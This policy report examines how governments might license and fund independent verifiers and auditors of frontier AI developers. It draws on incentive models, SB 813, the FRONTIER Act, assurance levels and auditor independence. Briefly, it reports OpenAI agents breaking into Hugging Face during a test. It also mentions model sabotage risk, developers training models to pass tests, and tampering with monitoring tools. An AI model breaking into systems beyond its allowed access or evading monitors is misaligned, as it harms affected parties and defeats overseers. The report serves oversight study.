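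In their model, a verifier chooses whether to spend money on good tools and staff. Being competent costs 1 unit more than being cheap. In the main example, a competent verifier catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time and a cheap one never does. Government pays 1.2 units. Developers see which kind of verifier they have before deciding how to behave. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some are safe only when the verifier is competent. Putting these numbers into the model's formulas gives the verifier's profit in each case:

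| Developers' behaviour | Bounty, competent verifier | Bounty, cheap verifier | Default pay, competent verifier | Default pay, cheap verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is competent | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why bounties fail. A competent verifier deters these developers from unsafe conduct, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the 1 unit it spent, while a cheap verifier loses nothing. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be nobody to catch. With default pay, the competent verifier earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 for this deterrence, and the cheap one must return its payment.

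Bova and colleagues then modelled 50 verifiers and 50 developers that tended to copy their more successful peers over time. With bounties, verifiers learned not to invest in competence, and developers behaved as if there were no regulation. With default pay, many verifiers invested and unsafe conduct fell. But once developers were habitually safe, a verifier that hadn't invested could earn 1.2, compared with 0.2 for a competent one, so verifiers cut back and unsafe conduct could return.

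The numbers are illustrative, and 50 developers is about ten times as many as there are at the frontier. The argument against bounties holds despite both objections, because it requires only that developers can see how good their verifier is. The argument for default pay requires something harder to arrange, because in the model government takes the payment back whenever a verifier misses unsafe conduct. Bova and colleagues recognise that this requires a separate institution to monitor developers.

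A small change to the model shows why that institution matters. Suppose government discovers only a fraction *q* of the misses, and pays *g*. When developers respond to a verifier's quality, a cheap verifier now earns *g*(1 − *q*) on average and a competent one earns *g* − 1. Competence is more profitable only if *g* − 1 > *g*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *g* > 1/*q*. Government therefore has to pay more than ten times the extra cost of competence if it discovers one miss in ten, and more than a hundred times that cost if it discovers one in a hundred. It could pay less if verifiers put down a deposit that they lose after a miss, but a young company might not be able to afford one.

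### Judging a verifier when disasters are rare

For catastrophic harm, *q* will be tiny if government waits for a disaster to reveal what a verifier missed. Suppose the developers that use a lax verifier have a combined 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. Their chance of avoiding one for ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90%. If another verifier is ten times as good, so that its customers have a combined 0.1% chance each year, their chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 99%, and both verifiers will probably have perfect records at the end of the decade.

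Government can learn almost nothing from those records. If it initially thought a verifier was equally likely to be good or lax, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the verifier is good only from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or about 52%. It would have to wait about 300 years for a 95% chance that a lax verifier's customers had caused a disaster, and by then revoking the licence would be too late to prevent the harm.

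This is a serious problem for any scheme that licenses verifiers by their outcomes. The proponents' main reply is to measure something that happens more often, as in Clark and Hadfield's count of successful attacks on drones. The same approach works for chatbots. If one verifier's customers release models that give dangerous help in 3% of test attacks and another's in 0.3%, then 1,000 attacks will produce about 30 failures in one case and 3 in the other, a difference government can see in days.

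A government that licenses private verifiers still has to know whether fewer test failures mean fewer disasters. They might not, because a determined attacker may need only one success and developers can train their models to pass a test they have seen. Clark and Hadfield suggest that regulators keep some attacks secret, which helps prevent developers from training for the test.

Government could also count smaller incidents. Ball suggests that once lawmakers have more data on real harms, they could set targets for verifiers, such as the number of incidents in which a certified developer's models led to injury or property damage. The count could also include near misses, such as a case in which a model gave someone working instructions for a weapon but the police arrested him before he built it. If there were 100 near misses for every disaster, the lax verifier's customers would have about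 ten near misses in a decade and the good verifier's customers about one.

However, nobody knows the true ratio, and a new kind of failure might come with no near misses at all. Counting each near miss against a verifier's licence would also discourage it from looking for them, since a verifier that looks harder will find more. It would be safer to punish verifiers for near misses that they hid or should have found, which is the same principle as Bova's default pay. Developers would have to report incidents directly to government so that it could compare their reports with the verifiers'.

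Another approach is to test the verifiers themselves. Hadfield and Clark suggest that government could check a private regulator's procedures by attacking the systems it oversees. They also expect competing regulators to expose one another's cheating, though regulators in a market of two or three might prefer to keep quiet. Their earlier paper describes an existing example in medical devices. Five countries accept audits from the same private auditors, and officials sometimes observe the audits. By August 2018, 14 auditors were serving 2,711 manufacturers, but Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to say how well the system worked.

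For frontier AI, government could go further and plant flaws in a model before verifiers examine it. If one verifier found 18 of 20 planted flaws and another found 6, government would learn more in a month than from decades of clean records. This seems the most promising way to deal with the rarity of disasters, because government could discover what verifiers miss without waiting for anyone to get hurt. However, the test would show only how well verifiers find the kinds of flaws government thought to plant.

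All of these checks, and the expert group that would license red-teaming companies, need skilled public staff. Hadfield and Clark accept that their market would reduce but not remove government's need for money and technical experts. Aviation shows what can happen when there are too few staff. Clark and Hadfield report that one federal inspector was responsible for overseeing nearly 400 manufacturing workers who did certification work on the government's behalf, and reviewed the work of nine of them in the 2014 fiscal year.

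## Writing independent verification into law

From 1 January 2027 California will have a law on independent verification organizations, but it will not require any developer to hire one. The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would require the largest developers to do so. The table compares the two with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. The FRONTIER Act has two columns because it would require two kinds of outside check. A "framework" here is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risk.

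| | California's SB 813, as signed | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Only those who volunteer | Signatories with the riskiest models | Large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| Who licenses the outsider? | A state agency designates it | Nobody | Nobody | Commerce Department |
| Who chooses and pays? | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer | The developer |
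| What does the outsider judge? | The risks of an AI system | The risks of a model | Whether the developer follows its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |
| Who sees the report? | No rule on audit reports | The EU's AI Office | The developer, then government and the public with redactions | The developer and Commerce together, then the public with redactions |
| What follows a bad finding? | Nothing automatic | The developer weighs it, and the AI Office can use its powers | Publication, and a possible fine for breaking the framework | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if danger is imminent |
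| What legal protection does the developer gain? | The audit counts as evidence | Easier proof of compliance with the AI Act | None | None |

### How California's bill lost its liability shield

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began as something close to Ball's bargain. According to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption would mainly have given the developer a ready defense that victims had to overcome.

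Legislators then removed the presumption, renamed the private bodies IVOs and gave a proposed California AI Standards and Safety Commission the job of designating them. Later drafts moved the commission to another department and let a different commission do the work if a separate bill created one. The final version has no commission and relies on the existing Government Operations Agency.

One draft of SB 813 would also have taken effect only if AB 1405, a companion bill for registering AI auditors, became law. The signed version dropped that condition. A company could be a registered auditor without being an IVO, because the register only lists who is in the business, while IVO designation means the state has judged an auditor's expertise.

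The Senate accepted the amended bill by 37 votes to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September as Chapter 179. An August essay on the website of LawAI, a legal research institute, describes SB 813 as having failed, but the amended bill passed afterwards.

Very little of the liability shield survives in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, and the victim can reply that the audit missed the fault. Courts would probably have listened to both arguments anyway. The law doesn't make a developer liable merely for failing to meet one of the standards, though the developer could still be liable under other laws.

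The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating and suspending IVOs. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Each IVO will report yearly on its methods and funding, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the result as a voluntary, flexible framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The framework gives careless developers no reason to use an IVO, but it may still be useful as a public list of competent verifiers, which a later law could require developers to use.

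### Other states and the EU

Connecticut kept more of the original bargain. Its pilot allows up to five IVOs, and a certificate from one helps a developer in court but doesn't give it full immunity. The pilot could show whether developers will pay for this limited protection. Virginia has only studied the idea so far.

Under SB 315, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier AI safeguards, starting in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

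Signatories to the EU's code agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's most serious risks, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through it, or if the developer searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The exception for failed searches is realistic while evaluators are scarce, but it also lets a developer avoid outside evaluation by searching badly.

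### Three tiers and three invented companies

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, sorts developers into three tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer has also taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. For a very large frontier developer, those figures rise to more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

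Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold:

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkspur | $20 million | $600 million | Frontier developer |
| Heron | $3 billion | $15 billion | Large frontier developer |
| Osprey | $30 billion | $50 billion | Very large frontier developer |

Larkspur must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control. Heron must do the same, register with the government, publish and follow a framework, and hire an outsider every year to check that it is following the framework. Osprey must do all of this and hire an IVO to assess continuously whether its framework and safeguards are good enough, including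 for models it uses only internally. The IVO must report at least every six months.

Heron spends well over $10 billion, and its models may be as dangerous as Osprey's, but no IVO judges its framework because its revenue is too low. A laboratory that kept its best model for internal research and sold little could stay in the middle tier for years. On 19 November, Trahan outlined revisions that would expand independent verification, but she has not released the full text, so it is unclear whether they would cover a company like Heron.

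The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half as many operations, only Congress could bring that company under the law.

### Following a framework and having a good one

The yearly auditor and the IVO have different jobs. Suppose Osprey's framework promises that staff will ask every model 50 questions about biological weapons before release. The auditor checks whether they asked all 50. The IVO has to decide whether 50 is enough and whether they are the right questions. The IVO, not the auditor, therefore has to apply the bill's test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

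The IVO sends its report to Osprey and the Commerce Department at the same time, which makes it harder for Osprey to soften the findings before government sees them. Osprey has 14 days to describe what it will do about the findings. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that response, and Osprey must pass the opinion on to the department.

If Osprey refuses access or fails to respond, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million a day. But the bill lists no penalty for a developer that replies on time and then declines to make the corrections. The department's rules might cover some of these cases, and an emergency order could cover the worst, but a serious weakness that isn't yet an imminent danger could go uncorrected. Trahan's revisions would fill this gap by letting federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

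### Who licenses the IVOs and checks the market

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The June draft of the bill, known as the Great American AI Act, gave this job to CAISI, as LawAI explains. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to keep the risk acceptable. The methods are still under development, so a careful official might struggle to find enough evidence to license anyone.

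The duty to hire an IVO depends on the first licence, so it would never begin if nobody qualified. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the Under Secretary then took six months to license an IVO that could take on clients, developers like Osprey would have until mid-2029 to hire one.

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to carry unacceptable risk. The IVO can defend itself by showing that it found the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer failed to make it. This standard is closer to strict liability than to negligence, because a careful verifier that missed an obscure flaw would have no defence. It also encourages IVOs to recommend every correction they can think of. Recommending too many is probably better than recommending too few when the risk is catastrophic,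 although a long list of minor corrections could hide an urgent one.

Only the IVO gains protection from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the IVO that assessed the model only if its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. There is a case for some protection, because a verifier with a hundred employees could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the threat of bankruptcy would keep firms out of a market that needs them. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so the IVO's main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing its licence. A cap on damages, instead of immunity, would give it more reason to be careful.

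The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the verifier market every year. The office would count the licensed IVOs, judge how independent they are, compare their capacity with demand and look for barriers to new firms. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when the market might still be very small.

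### Emergency orders

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. This power covers all three invented companies, even though only Osprey has an IVO to alert the Secretary.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, but an officer chosen by the Secretary might run it, and courts could not intervene before a final order except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. A company that defied either kind of order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

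ARI's version lets an order stand for 72 hours before the government needs a court's approval, compared with the FRONTIER Act's 45 days. A complicated technical dispute may well take more than three days to settle, but a mistaken or politically motivated order could do a lot of damage in six weeks. Letting a judge review provisional orders after a week or two would reduce that danger without making the government wait in an emergency.

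The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If ARI is right that the administration already blocks releases on unspecified grounds, the bill would require a written process for some of those decisions. Officials could still try to avoid that process by giving a different reason for the restriction.

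### Preemption

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply their general laws, which should include ordinary liability law. They could also regulate how businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. SB 813 would probably survive because it doesn't require developers to do anything. The Illinois audits are at much greater risk, though it isn't clear whether "new" obligations include those that states have already enacted.

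The June draft was broader but temporary. It would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed its scope, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, but the version they introduced has no end date. In December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia was still objecting to the earlier three-year limit, which he called "a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). His objection applies even more strongly to a permanent ban.

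The ban also starts too early. Preemption would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. If courts decided that the ban covered existing laws, California's disclosure rules would lapse before the federal ones began, which is the danger Khan warned about. Delaying preemption in each area until the matching federal duty takes effect would prevent this.

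States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and could sue developers that break the federal rules. A June FAQ from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argues that having several enforcers keeps the federal government from being "a single point of failure". State enforcement helps if a federal agency neglects its work, but not if a state thinks the federal standard is too low.

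Trahan's November revisions would turn the ban into a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. It won't always be obvious. For example, a state might require a yearly audit of every frontier developer, while federal law requires a more thorough assessment of only the largest. A workable floor would let both laws apply unless a developer could not obey both.

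The technology industry would rather have one national rule. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the same panel as Fiefia that inconsistent requirements are especially hard on smaller businesses. That may be true of AI law in general, but it is a weak argument against state laws that apply only to the few companies able to train a frontier model.

### Does the bill protect the biggest developers?

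A critic might say the bill would protect the companies it is supposed to check. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and the reporter Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that a federal bill modelled on those laws would therefore meet less industry resistance. An established company would benefit from a familiar rule that displaced stricter state laws and burdened new rivals.

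The sponsors answer that the thresholds spare newcomers. Rep. Scott Franklin, quoted in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says the bill covers only a handful of companies and leaves startups alone. He is mostly right, because a company has to spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years before it needs a yearly audit. If an audit cost $5 million, three would cost $15 million, or 1.5% of that spending. An IVO would cost more, but only companies with billions in revenue would need one. The bill also gives developers no immunity, and it bars a developer and its yearly auditor from holding a financial interest in each other.

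The shortage of verifiers could still favour incumbents. A company that grows into the top tier has 90 days to hire an IVO. If there were only two or three IVOs and the established developers had booked all their staff, the newcomer could break the law through no fault of its own. The Government Accountability Office could report the problem but not fix it. The bill should allow more time when no licensed IVO has capacity, as it already does before the first IVO is licensed.

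The test for acceptable risk is also biased toward popular models. Suppose two very large developers each have a model that carries $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. One model has a huge customer base and brings $50 billion of benefits, while the other is newer and brings $1 billion. The popular model passes and the newer one fails, although both pose the same risk to the public. A fixed limit on risk would treat them alike. Counting only the benefits people couldn't get from a safer model would also reduce the popular model's advantage.

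### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing AI systems after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

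Supporters then hoped for a hearing in November. Broadband Breakfast's 29 November article on the bill describes Trahan's rewriting and mentions no hearing.

OpenAI supports only part of the bill. Its own blueprint, unlike the bill, would not let government block a release. The company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has promoted what he calls "reverse federalism", in which similar state laws create a national standard before Congress acts.

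Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so someone will have to reintroduce this one after the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The roundup cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would preserve stronger state laws and require disclosures and audits when a developer uses AI to build new models with little human involvement.

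A stricter bill now has a better chance in the House. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal limit on how strict state rules can be and is drafting a testing and auditing bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announces an outline for an alternative bill.

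But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) concludes that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trahan may not need Obernolte's support to pass her revisions in the House, but she will need at least four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, and many more Republicans in both chambers to override a veto.

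## Auditing a developer and keeping the auditor independent

A law like the FRONTIER Act can make a developer hire an auditor, but an auditor who examines the wrong thing, or worries about losing the client, may write a favourable report on a dangerous company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for avoiding this. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, small organisations that evaluate AI models and would get more work if audits became normal.

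### An audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor arrives at Osprey, the invented company in the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Under the plan, the audit would go roughly like this:

1. Scope: The auditor and Osprey agree on which risks and which parts of the company to cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, behaviour nobody intended, theft or tampering, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.
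2. Standard: The auditor compares Osprey with its own safety framework, the law and the industry's best practice. It also checks specific claims, such as a statement that Osprey's filters block 99% of dangerous requests.
3. Access: Osprey lets the auditor test its models, with the safety filters on and off, and read internal documents. Osprey shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its models to pass them.
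4. Evidence: The auditor runs its own tests, repeats some of Osprey's and interviews staff. A form may show that the safety team approved a release, while an interview reveals that the team had an hour to decide.
5. Finding: The auditor decides whether Osprey meets the standard and how confident it is. If Osprey withheld something without a good reason, the auditor counts that against it, as financial auditors do.
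6. Report: Osprey can correct factual errors but can't change the conclusions. Its board gets the full report, a regulator may get it too, and the public gets a version without the secrets.
7. Follow-up: The auditor checks whether Osprey fixed the problems. The report also says what would make it out of date, such as a new model.

Follow-up has to be ongoing because a developer can change its product the day after the audit. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing things that change slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would add a review after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor daily changes in how the product behaves.

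According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had the same access as any customer. The few with more access worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published.

### Why the audit should cover the whole company

An audit can be right about one model and still mislead readers about its developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

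The auditor may examine Osprey's well-behaved public chatbot and never see an internal research model with fewer safeguards. It may also examine the right model in a setup that Osprey later changes by adding a tool or loosening a filter.

Small risks from individual actions can also add up to a large risk over a long task. Suppose each action a model takes has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. A tester who watches it take ten actions will probably see nothing wrong. But if Osprey uses it as an agent on a task that takes 500 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

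The last error concerns security. Osprey may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied them could run the model without Osprey's filters. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

To avoid these errors, they want the lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Hardware records can reveal work the company didn't mention. If Osprey can only explain what 80% of its chips were running, the auditor should ask about the other 20%. The auditor also needs to examine governance to judge how far to trust everything else, including who wrote a safety report and what pressure they were under.

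Internal use is the strongest reason for this broad scope. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test, so an audit limited to public products could easily have missed the danger. But a broad audit is harder to do well, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a standard method for combining evidence about models, chips and people into one judgement about a company.

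### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spent three weeks with a chatbot and one who spent three years inside the company can both report that they "found no serious problems." Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
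| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems | Deliberate concealment, and most of what happens elsewhere in the company |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the models' internals, plus safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The company did what it said in the areas examined | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems outside the sample |
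| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, training data and computing records, with authority to examine anything | The conclusions are very likely true of the company as a whole | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it would go to great lengths to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

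At AAL-1 the auditor mostly relies on what the developer tells it. At AAL-2 it gathers most of the evidence itself and checks that the model it tested is the one customers use. Audits at both levels are better at catching mistakes than lies. If a law rewards developers for passing an audit, an AAL-1 audit could earn a dishonest developer the same reward as an honest one.

AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety, since neither would trust the other's developers.

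For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-year if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and agreeing on methods. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

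Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. At $5 million a year, three years of audits would cost Osprey $15 million, or 0.03% of the $50 billion it spent on AI in that time. Annual AAL-1 audits would cost the much smaller Larkspur up to $1.8 million over three years, or 0.3% of its AI spending.

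Money is therefore not the main obstacle for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing lacks firm quality standards, enough auditors, strong incentives for developers to take part and the technology needed for the top two levels. Among other remedies, they propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

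### What happens when the developer hires the auditor

An auditor with full access may still fail to report problems if the developer is paying it. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the August AI Frontiers essay also published on LawAI's website, raises this objection to the main proposals for licensed verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act and the plans of Hadfield, Ball and Fathom, developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them. The essay argues that this gives verifiers a financial interest that may conflict with high safety standards. It proposes requiring developers to buy insurance instead.

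An auditor can have a strong financial interest in leniency. Suppose Osprey pays an auditor $2 million a year and would switch to a rival after a harsh report. The auditor's whole business is worth $20 million and would collapse if Osprey caused a disaster that the auditor should have warned about. If the chance of that is 1% a year, leniency has an expected cost of 0.01 × $20 million, or $200,000 a year. An honest, harsh report would cost the auditor ten times as much in lost fees, and it would struggle to replace the client because there are only about five frontier developers. An auditor that considered only money would therefore be lenient.

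In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, AI policy researcher Keller Scholl finds the same problem in the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid credit rating agencies to grade packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give a package the top grade, the bank went to another. The agencies had government certification, as licensed AI verifiers would, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

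An auditor's need for a good reputation is a weak safeguard, though it is the one usually cited. Arthur Andersen lost its customers after it failed to stop the fraud at Enron, the American energy company, but only once the fraud was public, and such punishment is unusual. Scholl notes that the accountants for FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000, and that governments avoid closing big accounting firms because so few are left. Reputation would protect even less against AI disasters, because they are so rare.

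Paying auditors with money that doesn't come from developers solves only part of the problem. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It still can't examine a developer that refuses access. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to soften its criticism, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

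### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

The best evidence on this conflict comes from a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors. Ordinarily, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

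The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly moved some of the factories to a new system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the measurements without warning, a practice called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average factory to about the 42nd percentile if emissions followed a bell curve. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

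The experiment tested random assignment, the central pool and the back-checks together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. A government that copied only one of them might see a much smaller improvement.

The basic lesson should carry over to AI, because AI auditors also need income and their clients also prefer good news. But an AI audit is harder to check. A second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit, whereas two skilled teams attacking the same AI model may find different flaws and may have no legal limit to compare them with. The developer may also have changed the model between the two tests, so it should have to keep a copy of the version the first auditor tested.

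Random assignment is also much less effective in a small market. If only three auditors are qualified, a developer has a one-in-three chance of drawing the same one again. The regulator must also consider expertise, since an expert on the theft of model weights may know little about biological weapons. Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could punish factories, and honest reports would probably have had less effect without that power.

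### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy below deals with a different part of the conflict, and some suit a small market better than others.

| Remedy | How it helps | Difficulty with few developers and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator assigns auditors | A developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | There may be only one suitable auditor to assign |
| Developers pay into a common pool | An auditor doesn't lose income after a harsh report | Someone has to set fees high enough for good work |
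| Auditors rotate | Long, friendly relationships end | A new auditor needs months to learn how the company works |
| Officials back-check some audits | A careless or dishonest auditor may get caught | Officials need the same scarce experts |
| Auditors are liable for careless work | An auditor has its own money at stake | A small firm can't pay for a large disaster and may leave the market |

Pooled fees and assignment by the regulator should be adopted together. If developers pay into a pool but still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor attracts more work. If the regulator assigns auditors but each developer negotiates the fee, a developer can pay a friendly auditor more. Both remedies work even with only three auditors, because they depend on who makes the decisions, not how many auditors there are. ARI's plan, in which the developer chooses one verifier and government assigns another,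 is a reasonable compromise if a legislature insists on letting developers choose.

Back-checks are the most valuable addition because they work even if only one auditor exists. They also make it cheaper to reward competence. In the adapted version of Bova and colleagues' model, if officials repeated one audit in five and always caught anything the auditor had missed, government would have to pay the auditor more than five times the extra cost of being competent.

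Rotation is the weakest remedy for now. If there were two auditors, each would soon be checking its own earlier work, and AAL-3 engagements last several years and require people who know the company well. Rotating individual staff every few years would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole audit firm. Liability would be more useful if it were capped at an amount a small auditor could insure against.

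Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

While governments considered these choices, Amodei voluntarily pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. These embedded evaluators would observe models during training and talk to staff, instead of testing a finished product from outside.

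Anthropic first announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for access or reporting, and no settled way to fund the evaluators. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has its own reasons to want people to trust the technology.

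The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, looks much more independent. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can remove narrow categories of information from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to what Anthropic removes. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's other researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

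This seems closest to AAL-2 because the evaluators can see how the company works but lack the complete access and authority that AAL-3 requires.

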